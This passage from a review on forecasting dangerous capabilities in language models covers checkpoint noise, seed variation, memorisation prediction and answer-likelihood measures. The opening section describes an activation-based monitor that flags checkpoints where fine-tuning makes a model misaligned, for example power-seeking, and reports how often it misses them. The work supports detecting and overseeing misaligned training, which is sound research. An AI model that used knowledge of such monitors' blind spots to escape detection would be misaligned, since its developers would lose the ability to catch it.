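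The monitor uses activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Before fine-tuning, the researchers gave each model instructions that embodied or contradicted seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each trait, the difference between the average activations in the two cases gave a direction $\mathbf{d}$. At every tenth training step, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activation $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ had moved along that direction since the start:

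$$\Delta s^{(k)} = (\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{(k)} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{(0)}) \cdot \mathbf{d}$$

A statistical model converted the seven numbers into an estimated rate of misaligned answers. The alarm went off when the estimate exceeded 6 per cent, the researchers' threshold for a dangerous checkpoint.

They tested the trait monitor on 36 runs that fine-tuned four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on datasets they had not used to build it. It missed 1.8 per cent of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0 per cent of safe ones. A similar monitor based on training loss missed 47 per cent and wrongly flagged 15.9 per cent. The trait monitor flagged no checkpoints in the 12 runs that stayed safe. All its mistaken flags came in runs that later became dangerous.

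But the alarm's median lead was zero. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the danger in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four. Because checkpoints were ten steps apart, they may have missed some leads of a few steps, but not leads close to Howe's 15 per cent of training.

This result shows that looking inside a network doesn't by itself give advance warning, though such warning may still have been possible. Nghiem and colleagues trained the monitor to estimate the current rate of misalignment, and one trained to predict the rate 20 steps later might have done better. The monitor also needed dangerous examples to learn from. When the researchers removed all harmful-advice data and one further dangerous dataset from its training set, it missed 68 per cent of dangerous checkpoints.

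### Outward signals in image models

Two studies of small image models give opposite impressions of outward measures. In one, *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026), the models first learned to represent properties of artificial images and then partly lost that ability in nine runs out of ten, while the training loss kept falling. Kakati tracked 11 signals that need no correct answers, including the loss, and applied standard methods for detecting sudden changes. Even the best combinations of signal and method, picked with hindsight, raised an alarm near the start of only nine out of 26 declines. Kakati could see the declines only by checking the models against known properties of the images. This is strong evidence against relying on the loss in that setting, but weaker evidence against answer likelihood, which does use correct answers.

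Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, found that outward measures gave some warning of a decline in performance. Monin trained small networks to classify handwritten digits, with a coloured pixel in each image that gave away the answer. Many of the networks came to depend on the pixel and did worse on images without it. A simple predictor took the past 100 steps of nine measures, including loss, confidence and the size of the weight changes, and predicted whether this would happen within the next 200 steps. It was right 71 to 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It was right 64 to 67 per cent of the time when it used only confidence and related output measures.

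In networks that never got worse, the predictor gave false warnings at 3 per cent of steps when it could use recent averages, variation and slopes, but at 75 to 82 per cent when it had only current values. A developer tracking answer likelihood should probably also base any alarm on its recent history rather than on a single low value of bits per byte. The predictor transferred poorly to another type of network, where its accuracy fell from 74 to 58 per cent.

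### Evidence gathered after the event

Most claims about internal precursors are weakened by hindsight. Researchers usually take a finished model that has an ability, work out which components produce it, and then look for those components in earlier checkpoints. Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all the evidence is retrospective in this way and that early-warning signals need prospective testing before anyone can rely on them.

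Their survey does list precursors of abilities other than copying. In one type of language model, attention heads that follow grammatical structure formed before scores on a grammar test improved, and suppressing those heads delayed the improvement. In another study, circuits for recalling facts formed while factual knowledge had plateaued, shortly before it rose quickly. These cases make it more plausible that precursors are common, but they don't show how often the same components form without the ability following.

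Howe's other experiments show how misleading a retrospective result can be. They concern grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples early and learns the general rule much later. One internal signal appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning. But in a test Howe specified in advance, it gave false alarms on new runs, and it turned out to respond largely to a change Howe had made to the training method. On another set of grokking runs, no signal could keep false alarms to 5 per cent, because networks that would never learn the rule showed more apparent progress than those about to learn it.

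Howe's three blind tests of copying avoid this weakness, but they are one author's work on one ability, in two-layer networks trained on artificial languages. Howe specified the tests in advance in a public repository that Howe controlled, not with an independent registry. The published record of failed predictions makes the results more credible, but nobody can assume they would hold for a large model without repeating the tests on one.

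### The reply on behalf of likelihood

The biggest obstacle to using precursors is that, as Howe acknowledges, nobody knows the precursors of most dangerous abilities. A previous-token head is a simple part of a simple circuit, whereas finding and exploiting a software flaw presumably uses many circuits. Researchers normally identify a precursor by studying a model that already has the ability, so they would have no such model to study before the first one acquired it. Measuring answer likelihood, by contrast, requires only a test and its answers.

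Copying may also be an unusually abrupt ability. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which many attention heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour, and their combined effect produced the sudden change. Performance on a test that draws on many skills could rise more smoothly than performance on any one of them. Where answer likelihood does rise smoothly before the score, the case against using it as a warning is much weaker.

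Where researchers know a precursor, the trap language suggests combining it with a likelihood measure. They can use the internal signal to filter out brief rises in likelihood that are not followed by the ability, and the likelihood measure to avoid false alarms from a component that formed for some other purpose.

Testing either kind of alarm requires runs in which the dangerous ability never appears. Howe points out that large developers have no such runs, but some models come close for biology. Barez and colleagues describe a project that trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove material related to biological hazards, and these models did not acquire the targeted knowledge. A developer could run a proposed alarm for a biology test on checkpoints from such training and count the false alarms.

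## Variation between checkpoints and variation between runs

When bits per byte falls from one checkpoint to the next, the cause may be real improvement in the model or only measurement noise. A developer who forecasts from other models faces a different uncertainty, because two runs with identical settings can produce different results. Whether the trend within one run is more trustworthy than the trend across models depends partly on the relative size of these errors and partly on whether the developer can reduce them.

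A simple formula separates the two. Write the score of run $r$ at checkpoint $t$ as

$$S_{r,t} = f(t) + u_r + e_{r,t}$$

Here $f(t)$ is the average path of all runs with these settings, $u_r$ is how far this run lies above or below that path, and $e_{r,t}$ is the remaining deviation at one checkpoint. The standard deviations of $u$ across runs and $e$ across checkpoints are $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_e$. If the developer knows $f$ and the checkpoint deviations are independent, averaging $n$ checkpoints of this run estimates $u_r$ with an error of about $\sigma_e/\sqrt{n}$. Using the average of $k$ other runs to estimate this run's path leaves an error of at least $\sigma_u\sqrt{1 + 1/k}$, which never falls below $\sigma_u$ however large $k$ is.

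The reasoning that favors the run's own history once there are enough checkpoints assumes that the developer knows $f$. In practice, the developer has to guess how $f$ continues, whereas a finished run has already followed it to the end. Averaging also doesn't remove the bias from an unfinished learning-rate decay, because that bias affects every seed.

### How much a score moves near the end of a run

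Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, give the wobble a standard definition. For scores $m_1, \dots, m_n$ at the last $n$ checkpoints of a run, with mean $\bar m$,

$$\text{noise} = \frac{1}{\bar m}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - \bar m)^2}$$

Their signal is the largest gap between any two finished models trained with similar computing power, again divided by the mean score:

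$$\text{signal} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j - m_k|}{\bar m}$$

The signal-to-noise ratio was designed for researchers choosing between training corpora, who need the difference between corpora to exceed the noise.

Over the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points. If the fluctuations were independent and normally distributed, that range would imply a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. The highest of the 30 readings would be nearly a point above the true level, so an alarm triggered by a single reading above its threshold will tend to go off early. Requiring two consecutive readings, as Howe did for copying, is a simple precaution.

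The next table gives the noise over the last 30 checkpoints of four OLMo 2 models, as a percentage of each model's mean score.

| Test | 1.5B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| MMLU | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.4 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 3.7 |
| GSM8K | 15.3 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| MBPP (programming) | 25.1 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
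| Minerva MATH 500 (competition mathematics) | 53.9 | 16.8 | 14.6 | 8.9 |

The smallest model's score on the competition problems had a standard deviation of more than half its mean. The ratio is high partly because the mean is low. It's still a bad sign for early warning, which uses tests the model mostly fails. A pass-fail score on such a test can double between checkpoints even if the model has learned nothing.

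Larger models aren't reliably steadier once the division by the mean is removed. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and code. They measured the average absolute change in score between consecutive checkpoints,

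$$\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{t=1}^{m-1}|S_{t+1} - S_t|$$

over the last fifth of each run's $m$ checkpoints. On multiple-choice questions, exam questions and tests of logical inference, this showed no steady decline with size.

Nishida and colleagues also found that the model's answers to many individual questions switched between right and wrong for long stretches of the 13-billion run, well past early training. Over the last fifth of that run, the standard deviation was 0.6 points for the overall score but 2.9 points for the multiple-choice category. Switches in opposite directions cancel out in an overall average, but evaluators can't rely on that in a dangerous-capability test with a handful of tasks.

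### Comparing runs that should be alike

Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters to compare the noise between checkpoints with the variation between runs. Ten models differed only in their initial weights and ten only in the order of their training data. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much the final scores varied across runs, after averaging each run's last checkpoints to reduce the checkpoint noise. Across benchmarks, the checkpoint noise at the end of a run had an $R^2$ of 0.82 with the variation due to initial weights, 0.86 with the variation due to data order, and 0.95 with the checkpoint noise over the whole run.

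These correlations mean that a test whose scores fluctuate between checkpoints usually gives different results for different seeds. A developer with one expensive run can therefore identify the unreliable tests without repeating it. But the correlations don't show which variation is larger. The $R^2$ values would be the same if scores varied three times as much between seeds as between checkpoints on every benchmark.

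Because repeat runs are expensive, researchers often judge a result only by the variation between checkpoints. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* counts a gain as stable when its mean exceeds its standard deviation across checkpoints from the second half of training. This rule reduces the risk of mistaking a chance result at one checkpoint for a stable gain, but it doesn't account for variation between runs. If $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_e$ were equal and the developer knew the average path, estimating a run's position from 20 independent checkpoints would give a typical error of about 0.22 standard deviations, compared with about 1.4 when estimating it from a single other run.

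Sibling runs can agree closely in their total scores but much less in their individual answers, as the 50 small Pythia runs show. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy at a given size was generally consistent across ten seeds. Only two runs, both with 410 million parameters, ended more than two standard deviations from their group's mean, and both had sudden spikes in training loss. A developer would see such a spike in the run itself but could not predict it from a sibling run without one.

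The same researchers measured agreement on individual answers with Cohen's $\kappa$, which is 1 when two models always choose the same option and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. On two science tests, models of the same size trained from different seeds settled at a $\kappa$ of about 0.5 and stayed there until the end of training. With four equally popular options, a $\kappa$ of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer about 62 per cent of the time. A run's checkpoint at around step 10,000, about 7 per cent of the way through training, also had a $\kappa$ of about 0.5 with the run's final answers, but this agreement kept rising afterwards.

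For most of training, a run's own checkpoint predicted which questions the final model would get right better than a finished sibling did. Part of the rise in agreement with the final model is automatic, since the last checkpoint agrees perfectly with itself. Also, none of these models exceeded 410 million parameters. A sibling may predict well whether a model will pass a test based on its total score across hundreds of questions, but it is a much weaker guide when passing means succeeding at one particular task.

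The average trend can also change direction. In the four smaller of the five model sizes, accuracy fell at some point between steps 10,000 and 100,000, and it fell most in the smallest models. Even precise measurements of the trend before the fall would not have predicted it.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) includes a small experiment on how much a model's final scores can still vary late in a run. The researchers took a 1.6-billion-parameter model 90 per cent of the way through training on 160 billion tokens and finished the training three times, each time on different text from the same source. The averages over ten tests were 55.5, 55.6 and 55.7 per cent, but scores ranged from 63.1 to 64.8 per cent on CommonsenseQA and from 73.8 to 75.1 per cent on ARC-Easy.

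The three versions were one model before the split, so any forecast made from its history would have been the same for all of them. On CommonsenseQA, even the best single forecast would have missed at least one version by 0.85 points. No method of reading the checkpoints from before the split can remove that error, because the model had not yet trained on the text that caused it. The error is small on these ordinary tests. It could be larger on a task that the model is just about to learn, but the experiment did not include one.

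Fine-tuning can produce larger differences. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed, which determined some starting weights and the order of the data. The results varied by roughly twice the 3.4 points of sampling error expected from a 1,000-question test. Sampling error comes from the choice of test questions, so it partly cancels when every checkpoint answers the same ones, but differences between runs remain.

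### Reducing the wobble

A developer can reduce checkpoint noise by changing the measure or by averaging. Heineman and colleagues tested bits per byte on 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. Using it instead of the usual score raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP and from 1.9 to 88.6 on Minerva MATH, a larger set of competition problems. On HellaSwag, where the usual score was already fairly steady, the ratio rose only from 11.8 to 14.9. The biggest improvements came on tests with written answers that small models seldom get exactly right, which is the kind of test that matters here.

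The ratio's signal is the spread among 25 models trained on different corpora, so it doesn't directly measure how well bits per byte tracks progress within a run. Some of that spread may come from style. Training on a corpus full of worked mathematics makes the wording of a mathematical answer more probable, whether or not the model can find the answer itself. This is less of a problem within a run on a fixed mixture, and the training curves for Minerva MATH look much smoother in bits per byte.

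Predicting bits per byte instead of the ordinary score also improved the researchers' forecasts from small models to a 13-billion-parameter one on 73 per cent of the benchmarks. It made them worse on some, including SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, where the relative error rose from 7.6 to 27.8 per cent. Relative errors in bits per byte and in the ordinary score are percentages of different quantities, so a 2 per cent error in bits per byte may correspond to a large error in the pass rate.

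Averaging is the more general remedy. Heineman and colleagues averaged the scores of each small model's final checkpoints before fitting their forecasts, and the error in predicting the large model's bits per byte fell on 20 of 30 benchmarks. The error fell from 7.5 to 3.9 per cent on GSM8K, rose from 7.7 to 8.9 per cent on HumanEval, and barely changed on ARC-Challenge, from 8.44 to 8.43 per cent. ARC-Challenge is also one of the two tests where Bhagia and colleagues' ladder had its largest errors. The problem there is evidently a systematic error in the extrapolation rather than noise, so cleaner measurements make the developer more confident in the forecast without making it more accurate.

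Another experiment tested whether the ranking of partly trained models matched their final ranking. At almost every stage of training, a moving average of each model's scores predicted the final ranking better than its score at a single checkpoint. This is good evidence for smoothing scores during a run, although predicting which of two models will do better is easier than predicting when one of them will pass.

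Nishida and colleagues averaged the weights of neighbouring checkpoints instead of their scores. If the checkpoints are close together, the averaged model's score is approximately the average of their separate scores. Moving a window of $n$ checkpoints forward by one then changes the result by

$$\bar S_{t+1} - \bar S_t \approx \frac{S_{t+1} - S_{t+1-n}}{n}$$

so a jump at one checkpoint counts for only $1/n$ of its size. In the 13-billion run, averaging weights reduced the standard deviation of the overall score from 0.6 to 0.4 points. It also raised the mean from 47.7 to 48.3 per cent, which the approximation doesn't predict. That fits the picture of weights bouncing between the sides of a valley, with their average nearer the floor. Averaging scores steadies the reading but leaves the models as they are.

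Averaging scores across checkpoints delays an alarm, a problem that matters less when researchers are comparing finished models. The average of the last $n$ checkpoints describes the run as it was $(n-1)/2$ checkpoints ago. With 20 checkpoints spaced 1,000 steps apart, the reading is 9,500 steps old, nearly 7 per cent of a run as long as Pythia's. The developer could instead fit a straight line to the 20 scores and use its value at the latest checkpoint. This removes the delay if the trend is straight, but raises the standard deviation of the reading from about $0.22\,\sigma_e$ to $0.43\,\sigma_e$. The plain average may be good enough when the trend is slow, but both methods will lag near a sudden rise.

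Heineman and colleagues found that adding questions generally improved benchmarks up to about 1,000 questions, after which some gained little. A set of about 30,000 questions written by a language model had more checkpoint noise than a 300-question sample of ARC-Easy. A small, carefully written test of hazardous knowledge is therefore not necessarily noisier than a huge automatically generated one.

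Setting an alarm threshold also requires an estimate of the noise. On most benchmarks, estimates from five checkpoints came within 20 per cent of the 30-checkpoint estimate about half the time or less, while estimates from 20 checkpoints nearly always did. This comparison overstates the reliability of 20 checkpoints, because they make up two thirds of the 30 they were compared with. A developer will probably need at least 20 closely spaced checkpoints, which is more than many published suites offer for any one stretch of training.

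### When runs fall into two groups

The differences between runs described so far are modest and roughly bell-shaped, but they can also be large and two-peaked. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes, varying only the seed, to add numbers of up to 35 digits. They then tested the models on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that handled the longer sums and a group that mostly failed, with few in between.

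If a fraction $p$ of runs succeed with an average score of $\mu_1$ and the rest fail with an average of $\mu_0$, the average over all runs is

$$\bar S = p\,\mu_1 + (1-p)\,\mu_0$$

As the models got larger, $p$ mostly rose gradually, and so did the average. But a researcher who trains one model at each size sees only a success or a failure at that size, so the curve may jump suddenly with one seed and climb smoothly with another. Below a minimum size (three layers in one series of models), no run learned to handle the longer sums. Just above it, the runs abruptly split into two groups, at sizes well below those where most runs succeeded.

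This is a serious problem for across-model forecasts. Two runs with identical settings land in different groups with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is a half when $p = 0.5$ and 32 per cent when $p = 0.8$. If a small model has a 20 per cent chance of acquiring some ability, five trial runs will all fail about a third of the time. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a forecast has to include the probability of success as well as the score of a successful run. Estimating that probability requires training with several seeds at each model size, which few developers of large models can afford.

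For addition, the two clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure of answer likelihood, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each sum. They then tested MMLU with Qwen2.5, an existing family of language models. Training 80 large models from scratch would have cost too much, so they made 80 versions of one trained model, each with its last attention layer and output layer randomised, and trained each version further on news text mixed with MMLU questions.

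When MMLU made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the half-billion-parameter models fell into two groups. One scored near zero because it did not produce valid multiple-choice answers, and the other scored at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The distribution of negative log-likelihood also had two clear peaks ($p < 0.001$ on a statistical test for a single peak). With 5 per cent MMLU, most versions failed, but the likelihoods formed clusters that were not visible in the accuracy scores. A 1.5-billion-parameter model given the 10 per cent mixture consistently scored at or above 25 per cent.

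The distribution of training loss across the 80 versions, by contrast, had one smooth peak. This counts against the view that equal loss means equal ability, at least near the point where an ability appears. It isn't conclusive, because the successful versions could still mostly be those with slightly lower loss. The set-up also differs quite a bit from ordinary pretraining. The versions shared nearly all their starting weights, and the main difference between the groups was whether they had learned the answer format, not how much knowledge they contained.

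A third experiment used small models trained from scratch to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a cruder one based on word order. When six-layer models were trained on a mixture that favoured the correct rule, most of the 80 seeds scored 100 per cent on sentences where the two rules give different questions, but some scored zero. The models that scored zero had learned the word-order rule, and a developer could not have worked out which rule a particular run would adopt by studying other seeds for longer.

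Variation between runs is the best argument for monitoring the actual run. If 60 per cent of runs acquire a dangerous ability, a developer who knew everything about the other runs could still only forecast a 60 per cent chance that this one will. Only measurements of the run itself could show whether it will.

A run's earlier checkpoints may not show how it will end. Zhao and colleagues grouped models by how they ended, which doesn't show when the two groups diverged. If they diverge early, a likelihood curve might reveal the outcome halfway through, but if they diverge only as the ability appears, the curves will look identical until then. The outcome might also depend on text that the model has not yet seen. In Howe's copying runs, an internal signal ranked the seeds, but the early rise in copying at first did not. This suggests that choosing the right measure may matter more than having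 the run's history.

### A head-to-head test on memorised text

*Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* directly compares the two sources of forecasts, on a problem where errors have consequences similar to those in a safety test. Language models memorise some of their training text, which can include private data. The researchers asked whether a developer could predict which passages the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model would have memorised by the end of training. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each passage and had it choose the most probable token at each step. The passage counted as memorised if the model reproduced the next 32 tokens exactly.

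The rule predicted that the finished large model would memorise a passage if a smaller finished model or an early checkpoint of the large model had memorised it. Precision is the share of these predictions that came true. Recall is the share of passages memorised by the finished large model that the rule had correctly predicted. The researchers cared most about recall, because missing a passage could mean training an expensive model that leaks it, while a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial.

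Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two kinds of predictor can be compared on one scale. The compute figures in the table are calculated from the models' nominal sizes and the number of text sequences each checkpoint had processed.

| Predictor | Cost, share of the full 12B run | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished 1.4B model | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
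| 12B checkpoint | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| Finished 2.8B model | 23% | 0.909 | 0.658 |
| 12B checkpoint | 30% | 0.915 | 0.575 |
| Finished 6.9B model | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12B checkpoint | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 12B checkpoint | 72% | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| 12B checkpoint | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

At similar compute, the finished smaller model had better recall in every pair, and the checkpoint had slightly better precision in the two pairs that used more compute. The results aren't exactly comparable, because the checkpoint analysis covered only passages from the first 23 million sequences, which every checkpoint had seen. The paper's own comparison at equal compute also favoured smaller models above about 10 per cent of the full budget, where the best predictor was the smallest model that could use up the given compute. Size made no difference at around 1 per cent, and larger models did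 better below that.

Neither predictor was good enough to forecast which passages the target model would memorise. Even a model more than half the target's size missed a fifth of the memorised passages, and a checkpoint 58 per cent of the way through training missed 29 per cent. Both were far better at confirming that a passage would be memorised than at ruling it out.

In their 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues cite this study as showing that checkpoints predict memorisation better than smaller finished models. The study's corrected figures don't support that when both methods use the same amount of compute. An error in the analysis code had substantially inflated the checkpoints' recall in an earlier draft of the study, and the researchers revised their conclusions when they fixed it. Biderman and colleagues also note that others have since replicated the work, and they still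 list predicting which passages a model will memorise as an open problem.

A developer who is training the large model anyway gets its checkpoints free, apart from the testing, but has to pay extra for smaller models, so comparing the two at equal cost isn't always right. Even so, someone who already had the finished 6.9-billion-parameter model would learn more from it than from the run's own checkpoints until the run was about 70 per cent complete. The developer could also use both and flag any passage that either has memorised. That would raise recall and lower precision somewhat, but the published figures don't include the overlap needed to calculate by how much.

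The researchers also suggested placing sensitive passages early in the training data, so that developers could use an early checkpoint to see whether the model was memorising them. This suggestion relied on a finding that a passage's position did not affect memorisation. According to Biderman and colleagues, later work with better methods found that models are more likely to memorise text they see late, and that they gradually forget earlier text unless they see it again. Moving a passage to the front would therefore affect whether the model memorises it, which is what the developer was trying to forecast.

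A memorisation test resembles a dangerous-capability test in that it has a known correct answer and a strict pass mark, so a model that gets 31 of the 32 tokens right still fails. But whether a model memorises a passage depends heavily on how often that passage appears in the training data and on what else the model has to store in its weights. An ability such as finding software flaws presumably draws on many texts, and a test of it averages over many questions. A small model could therefore predict a larger model's overall score on such a test better than it predicts whether the larger model will memorise a particular passage.

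The rule also depended only on whether a checkpoint had already memorised the passage. It did not measure whether the correct continuation was becoming more probable, as a likelihood trend would. A recall of 0.500 at the first checkpoint thus means that half of the eventually memorised passages were already memorised by then, so the rule detected these cases without giving advance warning. For the other half, tracking the likelihood of the correct continuations across the Pythia checkpoints would directly test whether a run's own trend can improve on its pass-fail results.

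## Whether answer likelihood rises before the task is passed

Answer likelihood can warn of an ability only if it rises while the model still fails the test, whether it is tracked along one training run or across finished models. When the model has to write out its answer, simple arithmetic gives good reason to expect this rise.

### From token probability to pass rate

Suppose the correct answer is ten tokens long and the model gives each token the same probability $p$, given the question and the answer tokens before it. The whole answer then has probability $p^{10}$. If the model samples each token from these probabilities, this is also the chance that it writes exactly this answer. The table gives this chance for several values of $p$, with the expected number of passes on a test of 100 such questions. The last column does the same for answers of 50 tokens.

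| Probability of each token | Probability of ten-token answer | Bits for ten-token answer | Expected passes in 100, ten tokens | Expected passes in 100, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.1 | below 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.006 | 7.4 | 0.6 | below 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.028 | 5.1 | 2.8 | below 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 3.2 | 11 | below 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1.5 | 35 | 0.5 |

Steady progress on each token therefore looks like a jump in the score. As $p$ goes from 0.5 to 0.7, the bits fall by half while the expected number of passes stays below three. A developer who tracks the bits over that stretch can see progress that the score barely registers. For an answer of $m$ tokens with an average loss of $\ell$ nats per token, the pass rate is

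$$P = e^{-m\ell}$$

so longer answers make the pass rate rise later and more steeply.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued more generally that many abilities appear to emerge suddenly because of the choice of score. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, they argued that exact-match scores jump while the underlying token probabilities improve smoothly and predictably with scale. They also surveyed the scores used in BIG-Bench and found no emergence under most of them, although *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, notes that their criteria for emergence are open to dispute.

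A small test can also miss a low pass rate. A model with a pass rate of 0.001 will usually score zero on 100 questions, and seeing one success would take about 1,000 attempts on average. For a 50-token answer in which each token has probability $p = 0.5$, the developer would need about $10^{15}$ attempts per success, but can compute the answer's likelihood in one pass through the model.

### Progress on the wrong tokens

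The arithmetic assumes that all the tokens improve together. Suppose instead that nine of the ten tokens are easy, with a probability of 0.99 each, and the remaining one is the fact being tested, with a probability of 0.001. The whole answer has a probability of about 0.0009, so its probability and bits per byte are almost the same as for ten tokens at 0.5. But further progress on the easy tokens can't raise the pass rate above 0.001.

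This can also produce a false alarm. If an earlier checkpoint gave each of the nine easy tokens a probability of 0.5, the likelihood of the whole answer has since risen about 470-fold, even though the model has learned only the phrasing and made no progress on the fact. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* found that models learn different tokens in separate steps, so a smooth average could easily hide one decisive token whose probability has not changed.

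Some evidence suggests that the choice of tokens matters in practice. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* ranked 18 reasoning models on six hard tests without running the tests. Loss on general web text had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the true scores. An existing method, which weights the likelihood of each token in a worked solution by a stronger model's probabilities, did no better, at 0.33. The best single measure, chosen on other tests, reached 0.54, and a combination of all 80 measures reached 0.81. The single measure chosen most often was the share of tokens on which the model's first guess matched the solution, with rare tokens counting for more. The models came from six families, and differences in style between families probably made plain likelihood a worse predictor than it would be within one run.

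Scores that give partial credit to the model's own writing have a similar weakness. One measure in the 2023 paper was token edit distance, the number of tokens that must change to turn the model's answer into the right one. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* questions whether this measures skill at arithmetic. A sum with one wrong digit needs few edits to correct, but it is still wrong. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024), token edit distance on a word-unscrambling task improved as models grew, then levelled off. It barely separated easy questions from hard ones and correlated poorly with exact-match accuracy.

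Partial credit does not always smooth out the jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) reports three writing tasks on which the jump remained under every score BIG-Bench offered, including several that give credit for partly correct text. This is evidence against the broadest version of the mirage claim. It is weaker evidence against the claim that answer likelihood rises before the task is passed, because those scores are all based on what the model writes, and the probability of the right answer can grow while the model still writes something else.

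### Competition from the wrong options

To answer a multiple-choice question correctly, the model must assign the right option a higher probability than a few specific wrong ones. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how this requirement weakens the link between training and score.

They broke the calculation of accuracy into steps. It starts with the log-probability of the correct option among everything the model could have written. Taking the exponential gives the ordinary probability $p(\text{correct})$. Dividing by the total for all the options on offer gives the correct option's share:

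$$s = \frac{p(\text{correct})}{\sum_i p(\text{option}_i)}$$

The model gets the question right if the correct option has the largest share.

For each question, the researchers then measured how closely the result of each step followed training compute across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, about 90 per cent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 between compute and the log-probability of the correct option. Converting the log-probability to a probability did not affect rank correlations, because it preserves the order. Only about 40 per cent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the researchers used the correct option's share of the total probability given to the options. Converting the share into a Brier score changed little, but converting it into accuracy weakened the correlations further. This ranking of the measures held in at least 82 per cent of the combinations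 of benchmark, model family and summary statistic that they checked.

The biggest loss comes when the wrong options enter the calculation. A model that gives the correct option a share of 0.4 answers correctly if three wrong options have 0.2 each, but incorrectly if one wrong option has the other 0.6. A share above 0.5 guarantees a correct answer, but below that the share alone often doesn't determine whether the answer is correct.

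The answer options also tend to become more probable together, as Xia and colleagues found with OPT. For example, an early checkpoint might give the correct option a probability of 0.001, the most probable wrong option 0.003 and the other two 0.0005 each. If a later checkpoint makes all four ten times as probable, answer likelihood improves by 3.3 bits, but the correct option's share of their total probability stays at 0.2 and the model still chooses the same wrong answer. Schaeffer and colleagues saw the same tendency, but the probability of the wrong options could vary by several orders of magnitude for any given probability of the correct one.

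The study included eight checkpoints of each of the eight Pythia sizes, seven checkpoints each of the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models, and 13 checkpoints of Amber, which has 7 billion parameters. It also included seven finished Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter INCITE model. Amber's checkpoints all come from one training run, so its correlations show a trend within that run. The 90 per cent figure held for every model family, which is good evidence that the likelihood of a correct answer usually rises within a single run as well.

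The likelihood of the correct answer changes predictably, but on multiple-choice tests much of that change has little to do with choosing correctly. The correct answer's share of the total likelihood given to the listed options is closer to what the test measures, but harder to extrapolate. A developer can at least record both and distrust an alarm if the likelihood has risen but the share has not. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to each wrong option of each question, but they leave open whether such trends can be extrapolated accurately.

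### A likelihood that stays flat

On some tests, the probability of the correct answer does not rise before accuracy does. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) plots accuracy and a log-probability measure for MMLU and CommonsenseQA. On both tests, the two measures stayed flat and then rose together. Du and colleagues had found the same pattern for MMLU with other continuous measures.

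The format probably explains much of this. In the standard MMLU prompt, the answer is a single letter, so there is no product of many token probabilities to hide gradual progress. A model soon learns that one of four letters comes next and gives each about a quarter of the probability. The likelihood of the correct letter should then stay near a quarter until the model can tell the options apart.

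On MMLU, the likelihood of the answer option's full text rises early, as it did in Bhagia and colleagues' ladder of small models. Whether likelihood rises early therefore depends on how the developer asks the question.

### Moving the onset by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues propose a different signal for cases in which every available model is at chance. They found that fine-tuning on a task lets weaker models score above chance, and that more fine-tuning data extends this to even weaker models. A developer can therefore fine-tune existing checkpoints on enough data that some score above chance, measure how much stronger a model must be to do so as the amount of data shrinks, and extrapolate to a model that has had no fine-tuning.

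They describe the score as flat until the pretraining loss $L$ falls to an onset $E$, and as a straight line after that. With $n$ fine-tuning examples,

$$S(L, n) = A\,\max\bigl(E(n) - L,\ 0\bigr) + B, \qquad E(n) = k\,(\ln n)^{a} + c$$

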